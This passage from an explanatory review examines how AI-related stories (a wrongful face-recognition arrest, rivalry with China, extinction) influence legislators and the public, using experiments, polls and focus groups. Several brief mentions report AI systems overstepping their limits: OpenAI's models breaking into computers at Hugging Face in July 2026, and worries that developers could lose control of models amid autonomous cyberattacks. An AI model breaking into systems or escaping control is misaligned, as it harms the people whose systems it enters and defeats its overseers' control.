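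These percentages are relative to the control group, so they don't show how many offices responded. If 5% of the control group responded, then 6.4% of the offices that received expert information and 6.7% of those that received a story would have responded. With roughly 2,400 offices in each group, the difference between expert information and a story would be about seven offices.

Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, and so did legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma, because the legislatures that most need information, some of which meet for only a month a year, are the hardest to reach. But the researchers could not assign staff or past laws at random, so the reasons for these differences are uncertain. One possible reason is that full-time legislatures have more people to read their email.

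### From a click to a vote

The experiment can't show which character made a story interesting, because the two stories differed in both their characters and their subjects. The Williams story has a named victim, with police officers or software to blame. The story about rivalry with China has a foreign opponent and, at most, a whole country as the victim. A sympathetic victim could have made up for a less appealing subject, or an appealing subject for a less sympathetic victim.

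To find out, researchers would have to change one element at a time. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* describes a trial on child maltreatment that came close. Some state legislators received national data, others data for their own state, and others state data with evidence of the economic costs. A similar trial on AI could describe only Williams in one email, add the police as the villain in another and add his lawyers as heroes in a third.

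The control emails in 2021 also linked to an organization's website, which recipients may have been less inclined to open than the story or fact sheet linked in the other emails. Some of the extra clicks may therefore reflect the linked material more than the wording of the email.

Aides often handle a legislator's email, so it is also unclear who clicked. *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, a review of earlier research, describes a test in which staff preferred to use and share story-based policy briefs, while legislators were more likely to use and share statistical ones. If aides did most of the clicking in 2021, the experiment may overstate how much stories appeal to legislators.

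An official who clicks on a story may still find its argument weak. The editorial *Learning for action in policy implementation* summarizes a survey of local officials by Dodson and colleagues, in which story-based briefs scored 42% for strength of reasoning, compared with 59% for ordinary briefs and 52% for briefs that emphasized risk. Only 4.5% of the officials answered, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

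Other field experiments have measured legislators' positions on policy proposals, an outcome closer to a vote. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) studied how staff briefings, cues and group discussion affect those positions. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the three AI stories.

Finally, the emails went out about a year before ChatGPT appeared, when many legislators had little reason to hold a view on AI and a message about it may have had novelty value. Opinion among local officials soon changed quickly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Between the two surveys, the share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be positive fell from 37% to 22%, and the share who expected it to be negative rose from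 35% to 55%.

### Whose story is it?

Until recently, most research on stories and policymakers was not experimental. *Using narratives to impact health policy-making* reviewed 18 studies, 15 of them case studies and none an experiment. Several newer trials on subjects other than AI suggest that stories can also put officials off.

*The power of lived experience in optimizing US policymakers' engagement* (Long, Loria and colleagues, 2024) describes five trials with fact sheets about substance use. The researchers emailed federal and state policymakers already known for their interest in the subject, sending 5,946 to 11,212 emails per trial, according to *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025). More recipients clicked on the fact sheet when the sender described their own experience of substance use, or their own reasons for studying it.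 When the sender told somebody else's story, fewer recipients opened the email, clicked or replied. Long told Brennen that policymakers may find secondhand stories inauthentic.

If so, the email about Williams should have done badly, because he didn't send it. Perhaps telling someone else's story helps when the subject is new to the reader but hurts when the reader already cares about it. The fifth trial also complicates Long's explanation, since emails about lived experience brought more replies than the control did, whoever sent them. Recipients usually decide whether to open an email before they read its story, so the drop in opens probably had something to do with what they could see in the inbox.

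Williams could write to legislators himself. The extinction story has no past victims who could write, but a researcher who has left an AI company can explain why they left. In the second trial, describing the sender's own motives was enough to increase clicks.

Bochon, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy*, invited 263 officials and advisers in Canada's Northwest Territories to a ten-minute online briefing. Half the invitations included the stories of two women whom public policies had affected unequally. The researchers expected the stories to help, but attendance was lower among people who received them (4 of 133, or 3.0%) than among those who did not (10 of 130, or 7.7%). Fourteen people in each group had accepted the invitation, so the difference arose after they accepted.

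A gap of six people is weak evidence that stories backfire, and chance could plausibly explain it (p = 0.09). When the organizers telephoned people who hadn't replied, most gave scheduling reasons, including the hunting season. The trial is better evidence that a moving story does little to overcome scheduling conflicts.

Other kinds of information also attract politicians. Senninger and Seeberg (2024), in *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*, emailed more than 6,000 candidates in the weeks before Denmark's 2021 local elections and offered them a report on climate change or public schools. The email highlighted one of four things at random:

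| What the email highlighted | Candidates who opened the report |
|---|---|
| Statistics on the problem | 26.9% |
| Public opinion | 26.5% |
| Rival parties' positions | about 24.4% |
| Media coverage | about 23.2% |

Senninger and Seeberg had expected rival parties to attract the most interest and statistics the least. In 18 interviews, politicians said they learned of problems from citizens and used statistics to understand them. Many felt that rivals and the media did not reflect real problems. The differences in interest are small, and only the one between statistics and media coverage is clearly larger than chance would explain. Still, the result fits the American experiment, in which expert information did about as well as a story. Advocates concerned about algorithmic bias might do best to send politicians both the account of Williams's arrest and the error rates.

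### Does Congress follow the public?

A story can also reach politicians through the public. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) examined whether members of Congress talk more about AI when the public does. The data cover 2017 to 2019 and include 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used keywords to identify three frames: innovation, ethics and competition with other countries. The main estimates compare ordinary weeks with weeks in which the public tweeted one standard deviation more than usual.

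| Subject | Congress's usual tweets per week | Extra tweets in a busy week | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. In the other direction, a busy week in Congress was associated with only 2.4% more public tweets. In a second model, which tracked all three groups over the following weeks, the public also led Congress. Schiff contrasts this with a 2019 study of 100 policy topics by Barberá and colleagues, who found that the general public did not lead Congress.

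Schiff's study provides good evidence that attention to AI spreads from the public to Congress, but leaves open whether concern about ethics or China does. Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress only when it discusses AI in general or as a source of innovation, which is a stronger claim than the estimates support. The estimate for ethics is smaller and less certain than the one for innovation, but the two could easily be the same. If the estimates are treated as independent, the p-values imply a gap of about 7 percentage points with a standard error of about 12. The estimate for competition is close to zero, but Congress tweeted too little to rule out an effect as large as the one for innovation.

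People who use the hashtag #AI are also not typical of the public. Only 5% to 8% of their tweets mentioned ethics, and Schiff suspects that they differ from the academics and campaigners who specialize in AI ethics. Almost none of Congress's tweets about AI mentioned ethics or competition at first, but later about half mentioned ethics and about a quarter mentioned competition. Members must have picked up those subjects mostly from other sources. Schiff suggests that military and foreign policy experts were the source for competition.

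Schiff's *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, an analysis of the early US debate about AI, found that broad statements about ethics often failed to become specific solutions. In those cases, officials had a victim but no moral, which is the NPF's term for a policy solution.

### How AI became a party issue

Schiff and Schiff found no difference between the parties in 2021, but the parties have since had more to disagree about. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied 2019 to 2022, when state AI laws often had bipartisan support. They surveyed 129 legislative offices in 44 states and followed four debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which remedy they propose, who takes part, and which established policy area the issue becomes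 attached to.

Advocates can exploit the last of these by choosing the policy area where a proposal will meet the least resistance, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". For example, an advocate could use the Williams story to support a bill on policing, where the parties already have fixed positions, or a bill on how government agencies buy software, where they may not. The victim would be the same in both cases, but the villain in the second might be careless purchasing instead of the police.

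This became harder as AI grew more familiar. According to Jacobson and colleagues, AI became tied to issues already associated with one party, lobbyists became better organized, and vague agreement turned into disputes over stronger rules. President Trump's later orders against "woke AI" and against state anti-discrimination rules fit this pattern. A Republican legislator who in 2021 clicked on a story about a wrongful arrest might now see it as a Democratic story.

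The evidence for early cooperation has two weaknesses. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part in the survey, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. The case studies covered only bills that became law, so they left out any that stalled because the parties could not agree.

The survey by Hatz and colleagues found that support for government regulation of AI rose between 2022 and 2023 from 43% to 68% among Republican local officials and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The gap halved from 32 points to 16, which seems at first to contradict the account of growing division. But the two parties differed more over particular policies than over what AI would do. Officials can agree that AI will cause harm, and even that government should regulate it, and still disagree about the remedy, which the NPF calls the moral of the story.

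State bills show a similar pattern. On the Niskanen Center's podcast *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi described a study of 181 state AI bills up to 2022. Democrats were more likely to support bills that protected consumers, such as a ban on software that rejects job applicants because of their names. Support for bills to attract investment showed no clear party pattern. Consumer protection, the usual remedy in stories about algorithmic bias, was therefore already more partisan than the promise of economic growth before ChatGPT appeared.

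The race story has not reliably won votes either. Supporters of the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws used it, but Congress rejected the ban in a decision that Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) calls "essentially unanimous". Members may have believed that the race was real and still objected to taking power from the states. Trump then pursued the same aim by executive order. According to Schneier on Security, this made each faction's position on AI clearer.

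A story's effect on a legislator may also depend on which party leaders and voters repeat it. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from CSMaP, a research center at New York University, reports that state legislators respond to constituents and national politicians, and most strongly to politically engaged partisans in their own states. How much any of this affects AI laws is uncertain. According to *Regulating AI* (2026), an analysis of reports by state committees on AI, little is known about what policymakers consider when they write such laws.

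### Briefing lawmakers on extinction

Parinandi told the podcast that governments were treating AI as "a fairly normal policy problem" rather than as a possible cause of extinction. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk, has tried to change that by meeting lawmakers in person. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes meetings with British parliamentarians from several parties between late 2024 and May 2025. A little over a third sat in the House of Commons, and the rest in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The number of meetings had doubled by the time García Martínez wrote a follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

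*ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* says the group briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year, and that more than 110 British lawmakers recognize superintelligence as a national security threat. It also credits the group's work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Eleven members of the Commons from three parties later sponsored an amendment on catastrophic AI risk, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* advises campaigners not to open with extinction, but acknowledges that a three-person team persuaded over a hundred parliamentarians by doing so.

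Publicly joining a campaign is a much bigger step than clicking on a link, so the extinction story doesn't drive all politicians away. But ControlAI did not run an experiment in which similar lawmakers heard the bias story or a dry technical briefing instead. Those who agreed to a meeting may already have been worried, and a patient conversation may have persuaded them as much as the story did. "National security threat" is also a familiar category to legislators, who could accept it because they fear terrorists or a hostile state, without expecting AI to kill everyone.

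By September 2026, American lawmakers from both parties were proposing AI safety measures amid concern that developers might lose control of their models. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) links that concern to recent cyber incidents. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic became public in the same weeks and may also have contributed.

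## Which stories and characters move the public?

Experiments on climate change, fracking and other subjects suggest that people who like a story's hero are more willing to agree with the story, while villains have mixed effects. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on AI that changes only the hero or only the villain. Researchers and campaigners have instead compared whole messages. In two tests that ranked different harms from AI, extinction was the least effective subject for getting people to act, although other studies suggest that hearing about it can change what people believe.

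### Heroes and villains in other debates

*Narratives as tools for influencing policy change* (Crow and Jones, 2018) reviews the research for people who want to use stories to influence policy. It suggests emphasizing what the hero does and playing down the opposition, which amounts to an angel shift. In the best-known study of heroes, Jones (2014) reported that the more readers liked the hero of a story about climate change, the more they agreed with the story.

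An experimenter can randomly assign the hero of a story, but not how much readers like that hero. People who already worry about the climate may like an environmental hero because they agree with the story, so readers' views probably affect how much they like the hero, as well as the other way around.

The findings on villains are less consistent. Villains' effects varied in Jones's climate study, and McBeth and colleagues found them divisive in a 2017 study. In stories about fracking, Zanocco, Song and Jones found that villains worked indirectly, by strengthening or weakening other influences on opinion. Crow and Jones still consider villains important because they establish who is to blame. The review reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so a campaigner can't use it to estimate how many readers a likable hero would win over.

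The advice on portraying victims is to show a single person where possible and to use statistics only as support. A narrator can easily do this with Robert Williams's wrongful arrest, but can do it in the extinction story only by picking one person to stand for everybody.

The sociologists Kelly Bergstrand and James Jasper classify characters by strength as well as by whether they are good or bad. Audiences, they argue, see heroes as good and strong, victims as good and weak, and villains as bad and strong. A character who is bad but weak is a minion, whom people tend to despise more than fear. This suggests a difficulty with casting a superintelligence as the villain. It is about as strong as a character can be, which makes the danger serious but also makes it hard for the audience to find a hero who could plausibly win. Nobody has tested this inference on stories about AI.

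### Why a story might persuade

Part of the explanation is emotional, since people who care about a character may come to care about the policy that would help that character. But Crow and Jones warn against an "empathy fallacy", the belief that an authentic and moving story will persuade everyone. Readers interpret emotional appeals, like facts, through their existing biases. A reader who trusts the police may feel sorry for Williams and still think officers should keep using face recognition.

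Psychologists also study absorption in a story, which they call "transportation". An absorbed reader has less attention left for arguing with the story and may not ask how often such things happen. This could help any of the three AI stories, but it favors those with scenes readers can picture, such as an arrest in front of a family.

The most consistent evidence in NPF research is that stories have more effect when they fit people's prior beliefs. Stories that match people's values have strengthened their existing beliefs, made them more likely to accept new policies, affected what they remembered and increased their empathy. If this holds for AI, a story may do more to strengthen the beliefs of people already on the narrator's side than to convert opponents.

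Brodeur and co-authors tested messages about AI's energy use and found that it made very little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. The content mattered more, with negative messages raising support for regulation and lowering support for government subsidies. Scientists and journalists are both outsiders, though, so the messenger may still matter when an executive warns the public about the company's own product.

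Factual information can also change people's minds. In an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv, more than 1,500 workers received tasks from either a human manager or an algorithmic "AI boss", and weeks later the researchers asked for their views on using AI in public policy. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) reports that working under the AI boss had little effect on those views, while factual information shifted them significantly. This suggests that campaigners would be wrong to assume personal experience always persuades people more than information does, although getting a few tasks from a software manager is a much milder experience than being wrongfully arrested.

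### Near harms against extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigners should begin with harms that are near and personal. It gives three reasons why warnings about extinction fail to mobilize people. First, reminders of death make people defensive. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapidly accelerating AI sound unrealistic. Third, people engage more with information they can relate to themselves, and extinction is hard to relate to because nothing like it has ever happened.

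All three ideas come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to AI. The idea about death is also hard to reconcile with their main example of a story that caught the public's attention, the suicide of Adam Raine, which his family blamed on a chatbot. Perhaps the difference is that readers fear for a child in that story and for themselves in the extinction story, but nobody has tested this.

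Their own test, in October 2025, was about which messages appeal most. They showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question displayed four messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. The simplest score for this kind of test is:

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

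Jobs scored highest, followed by children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health came next, and existential risk came last. The three messages about children did almost equally well, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording. But one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. The paper's abstract says existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of the six themes.

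Every question in such a test produces one winner and one loser, so the scores balance out around zero and some theme has to come last. If 30% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 28% after reading about extinction, extinction could still lose nearly every comparison. The test also recorded what people found compelling rather than what they did. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected them to politics, because they thought retraining was up to them.

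The four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They say they want to build public pressure for AI regulation. They consider extinction a real danger and would presumably have been glad to find that stories about it moved the public, so the result isn't simply what they wanted to find.

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 it ran a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives some of the scores on the lab's index:

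| Harm | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Environment | 100 |
| Jobs | 58 |
| Relationships | 38 |
| Extinction | 14 |

More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. That figure covers everyone in the trial, so it can't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often. The index doesn't show this either, because a score of 14 doesn't necessarily mean that reading about extinction led to a seventh as much action as reading about the environment.

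Extinction came last in both tests, which used different methods in different countries. This is fairly good evidence that it was a weak way to mobilize the public at the time. The top theme differed between the tests. Jobs came first in the American one, but it didn't include an environmental theme, which might have done better, so campaigners can't simply combine the two rankings.

The lab requested $52,750 in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* for a research project built around such experiments. It listed the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund among its donors over the previous year. A climate funder might welcome the finding that environmental harms mobilize people best, but the lab registered its plan for the trial in advance, which left it less room to steer the result. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* objects to testing messages "designed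 to raise alarm about AI" at all and predicts a flood of them. The objection has some force, because the messages that work best don't necessarily describe the most serious harms.

Neither test isolated the effect of characters, because a message about jobs and one about extinction differ not only in the victim and the villain but also in how soon the harm arrives and how likely it sounds. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* offers an explanation based on characters: total extinction leaves no survivor to root for and no role for the reader. The essay credits this explanation to Trippenbach and colleagues, but the third reason they give is the lack of personal reference points. The explanation is plausible, though it is the essay's own and neither test examined it.

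### An hour at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told the extinction story to about 180 people at Harvard. He spoke for 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and could match both sets of answers for 89 people.

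Respondents' average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though 61% didn't change their answer.

| Familiarity with the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
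| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The story had the most effect on people who were new to it. The fall among experts comes from just two people, so it could easily be chance.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Afterward, 96% agreed, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from people being polite to the speaker, who was also a co-author. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because they were unconvinced, the results overstate the effect.

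An even shorter exposure seemed to work in a pilot by Wilson, in which people spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are probably too high, because asking people whether they have changed their minds encourages them to say yes. Still, Hoes and Gilardi also found that stories of future catastrophe raise concern, in much larger experiments summarized in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. So the extinction story can change beliefs, even if it does little to get people to act.

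### Executives, machines or China?

The FrameWorks Institute came closest to directly comparing villains in stories about AI when it tested two messages in its survey of American adults. Both described a "rigged" system in which AI serves those in control and harms Black, Brown and low-income communities most, but one blamed the wealthy and powerful and the other blamed big corporations. The institute published the wording of both messages but reported no results for either.

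It did publish results for another pair of messages. The first said that AI "echoes" the biases of society. The second added that the powerful have a lot of control and the rest of us very little, and that AI echoes the interests of the powerful. Compared with people who read nothing, readers of the first message scored 1.75% higher on understanding that biased generative AI causes harm, and readers of the second scored 6.50% higher. Only the second difference was statistically significant.

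This only suggests that naming a villain helps. A significant result for one message and an insignificant one for another doesn't establish that the two messages differ. The institute also tested 32 messages over three rounds, with five sets of questions in each. If it checked every message against every set, it made at least 160 comparisons, and about eight of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no message worked. The surveys also asked about support for policies, but the institute published only effects on understanding.

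In interviews and focus groups, the FrameWorks Institute also found a way to make AI itself seem less like a villain. Some participants who had said AI could one day "take over" seemed reassured when they read that it isn't conscious in the way humans are. The institute recommends saying this because it shifts attention to the people who build and use AI. But the reassurance may be misplaced, since a system doesn't have to be conscious to break into other computers, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face in July 2026.

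The research company Engagious also tested the story of that break-in. In July and August 2026, it ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions to a script as they heard it. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) names no client. The first script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second script replaced the executives with the break-in, which most participants hadn't heard of. According to the company, many were horrified, and the danger no longer sounded like fearmongering.

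The executives were narrators in the first script, not villains, so the comparison is between a warning and an event. It also wasn't controlled, because the company changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as by replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. Even so, the result raises doubts about how long extinction will stay at the bottom of the rankings, since the Seismic and Social Change Lab tests both predate the break-in. By September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) was reporting that people outside the labs increasingly heard such warnings as a safety alarm.

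China worried conservatives more than liberals in these groups. Participants feared that China would get advanced chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men also objected that American rules would not restrain China, which is the race story's standard argument against regulation. But most of those men supported a binding international agreement. They accepted China as the villain, as the race story does, but preferred a moral that many people who warn of extinction would share.

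Engagious also tested an optimistic script, whose arguments it calls weak. Participants doubted many of the script's promises about health, food and the economy. The test would be fairer if AI's supporters wrote their own script.

None of these tests kept the harm the same and changed only whether an executive, an AI system or China was responsible. Most claims about characters in AI stories therefore still rest on research into other subjects.

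| Claim | Evidence from other subjects | Evidence on AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who like the hero agree more | Jones's climate study | No published test |
| Villains have mixed or indirect effects | Studies of climate change and fracking | The messages about "the powerful" suggest a benefit, for understanding only |
| A single victim moves people more than statistics do | Research on charitable giving | No published test |
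| A story works better if it fits the audience's beliefs | Several policy debates | Liberals and conservatives reacted differently in focus groups |
| It matters who tells the story | Mixed | Little difference between a scientist and a journalist |

### From worry to action

People can believe that AI is dangerous without supporting a particular law. They can also support a law without doing anything to get it passed or accepting the story behind it. In the first round of dial tests, participants backed six policies, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophe.

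Support for regulation is high almost everywhere. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, asking them to choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals that put safety first than those that put innovation first. This preference was stronger among people who considered AI risky or expected it to affect them personally, but did not vary with left-right ideology.

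The link with personal effects fits the case for starting with near harms. But the researchers randomly assigned the proposals, not people's worries, so they can't show that making AI feel more personal would make people more cautious. The finding about ideology seems to conflict with the dial tests, where conservatives distrusted "more regulation" as a concept, but those conservatives were receptive to specific rules, which is closer to what Lundgren and Tallberg asked about.

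National polls show similar majorities. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development, and reports that 89% of Britons want an independent regulator. *UK Compass*, based on a survey of 2,774 British adults, also finds overwhelming support for more active regulation.

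Yet AI ranks low when people list the most important problems. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries in June 2025, it came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, even though 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Figures on fear of losing control of AI are less dependable. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the foundation's research as evidence that this fear is steady at around 60%, while *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the foundation found a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. These findings can't both be right unless they come from different questions.

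Some people have responded privately by using AI less, which puts little direct pressure on legislators. In a 2026 survey, 42% of people in Britain said they deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of concerns about privacy and security (King's College London, *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, 2026).

Public protests about extinction have been small. PauseAI, which campaigns on the subject, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. In the same period, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data center in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project was dropped. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* presents this contrast as the Social Change Lab result "written in behaviour". The comparison is lopsided because signing a petition takes much less effort than attending a march. Residents could also hope to stop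 one building, while the marchers were trying to change a worldwide industry.

Anger may help to explain who acts, since it was the only emotion that predicted action in the Social Change Lab trial. Flinders University's *Climate change outrage fires up protests* (2026) also reports that outrage and moral conviction are behind both everyday climate activism and more radical protest. People usually get angry at somebody, so a villain might matter more for action than for agreement. If so, campaigners would have to choose between a likable hero, who helps a story persuade, and a hateful villain, who gets its existing supporters to act. A trial could test this by counting the signatures the same story attracts with and without a villain.

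The story of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 had villains and reached a wide audience. Fortune (2026) counted it as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety from leading AI companies since 2023, but it spread much further than the others. Senior colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon, which may have made the warning harder to dismiss. Another Fortune article (2026) pointed out that Coxon's main appeal was to fellow researchers and gave ordinary readers nothing to do. Other people on social media told readers to call their legislators.

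## Does competition between the stories distort which risks get attention?

Attention is distorted when a risk gets more or less of it than it merits. Researchers can estimate how much attention a risk gets by counting articles, speeches or laws. How much it merits depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and whether attention would help to prevent it, and people who tell different stories about AI disagree about all of these.

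Experts disagree too much about existential risk from AI to provide a benchmark for how much attention it should get. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. With about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance to 8,000. Someone who accepts the 5% estimate will find almost any amount of coverage too small, while someone who accepts the one-in-a-million estimate could reasonably give priority to harms that are already happening.

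Polling more experts doesn't solve the problem. The same survey found that AI experts who knew least about safety research worried least about catastrophe. Perhaps reading that research would worry them more, or perhaps only people who are already worried read it. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that researchers were far more engaged with AI's near- and medium-term effects than with existential risk, but we can't infer from their focus how likely a disaster is.

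The distraction hypothesis is the narrower claim that attention to extinction risk reduces concern about AI's present harms. It could be false even if attention is badly distorted, for instance if the public neglects both kinds of risk. It could also be true without any distortion, if people used to worry too much about present harms.

A risk can also lose its share of attention while getting more attention in total. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI one year, 20 on bias and 10 on extinction. The next year it publishes 200, with 30 on bias and 60 on extinction. Bias has fallen from 20% of the coverage to 15%, but the number of articles about it has risen by 50%. Some complaints are mainly about the share. AlgorithmWatch says in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously, but objects that superintelligence gets "outsized attention"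 when existing models already need governing.

### How unlikely does a disaster have to be?

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) partly answers the question of which risks deserve attention. Price argues that the worse a disaster would be, the lower its probability must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

The philosopher Price cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Managers had overruled engineers who warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real risk at about one in 100. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, at about one serious accident in ten million flights. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is 10,000 times that limit,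 so a critic who offers that estimate has not given a reason to ignore the risk.

Price concludes that the burden of proof is on people who want to set the risk aside. Criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution for a similar reason, since convicting an innocent person is a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one.

One objection is that anyone could then demand attention by describing a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that we should consider the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good answer to a crank, but it is less decisive when experts disagree as widely as Yampolskiy and LeCun do. Price could still reply that such disagreement is a reason not to dismiss the risk.

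People who believe that losing to China would mean permanent subjugation can use the same principle to claim a low bar for taking their own disaster seriously. The argument supports giving extinction some attention, but it doesn't settle how much, or whether a pause, a treaty or more research is the right response. It also doesn't require neglecting present harms. Price wants one community to work on both kinds of risk, partly because decisions about a technology now can limit the choices available later.

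### Five headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction hypothesis in three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic danger. A second group read about AI's present harms and a third about its benefits, while a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups.

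Participants in the first study rated what AI was capable of causing. Hoes and Gilardi then realized that this question might mix up a harm's likelihood with its impact, so they asked about each separately in the second study. They asked all three questions in the third.

| Effect of the extinction headlines on ratings of | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 in Study 1 (adjusted P below 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
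| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 in Study 1 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 in Study 2 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 in Study 2 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, so they adjusted the P-values to allow for chance results.

The extinction headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe but did not consistently lower concern about present harms. One result supports the distraction hypothesis. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The adjusted P-value of 0.051 is too close to the threshold to justify ignoring the result on that basis alone, but the result did not replicate. Study 3 found a small rise, and its unadjusted P-value of 0.45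 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4. A fall as large as the one in Study 2 is therefore unlikely among Americans. Study 3 had no British participants, so an effect limited to Britain remains possible.

Participants rated catastrophe as less likely than present harms but gave the two similar scores for impact. It is odd to score a global catastrophe about the same as biased software or misinformation. Many people may have given a high number to anything that sounded serious. If so, the scale is too coarse to register some changes in concern.

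Reading five headlines once is also very different from living through months of coverage. Participants could give every danger a ten, but a legislator who spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't also spend it on hiring software. Hoes was suitably careful in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying only that talk of distant dangers does "not automatically" make people less alert to current ones.

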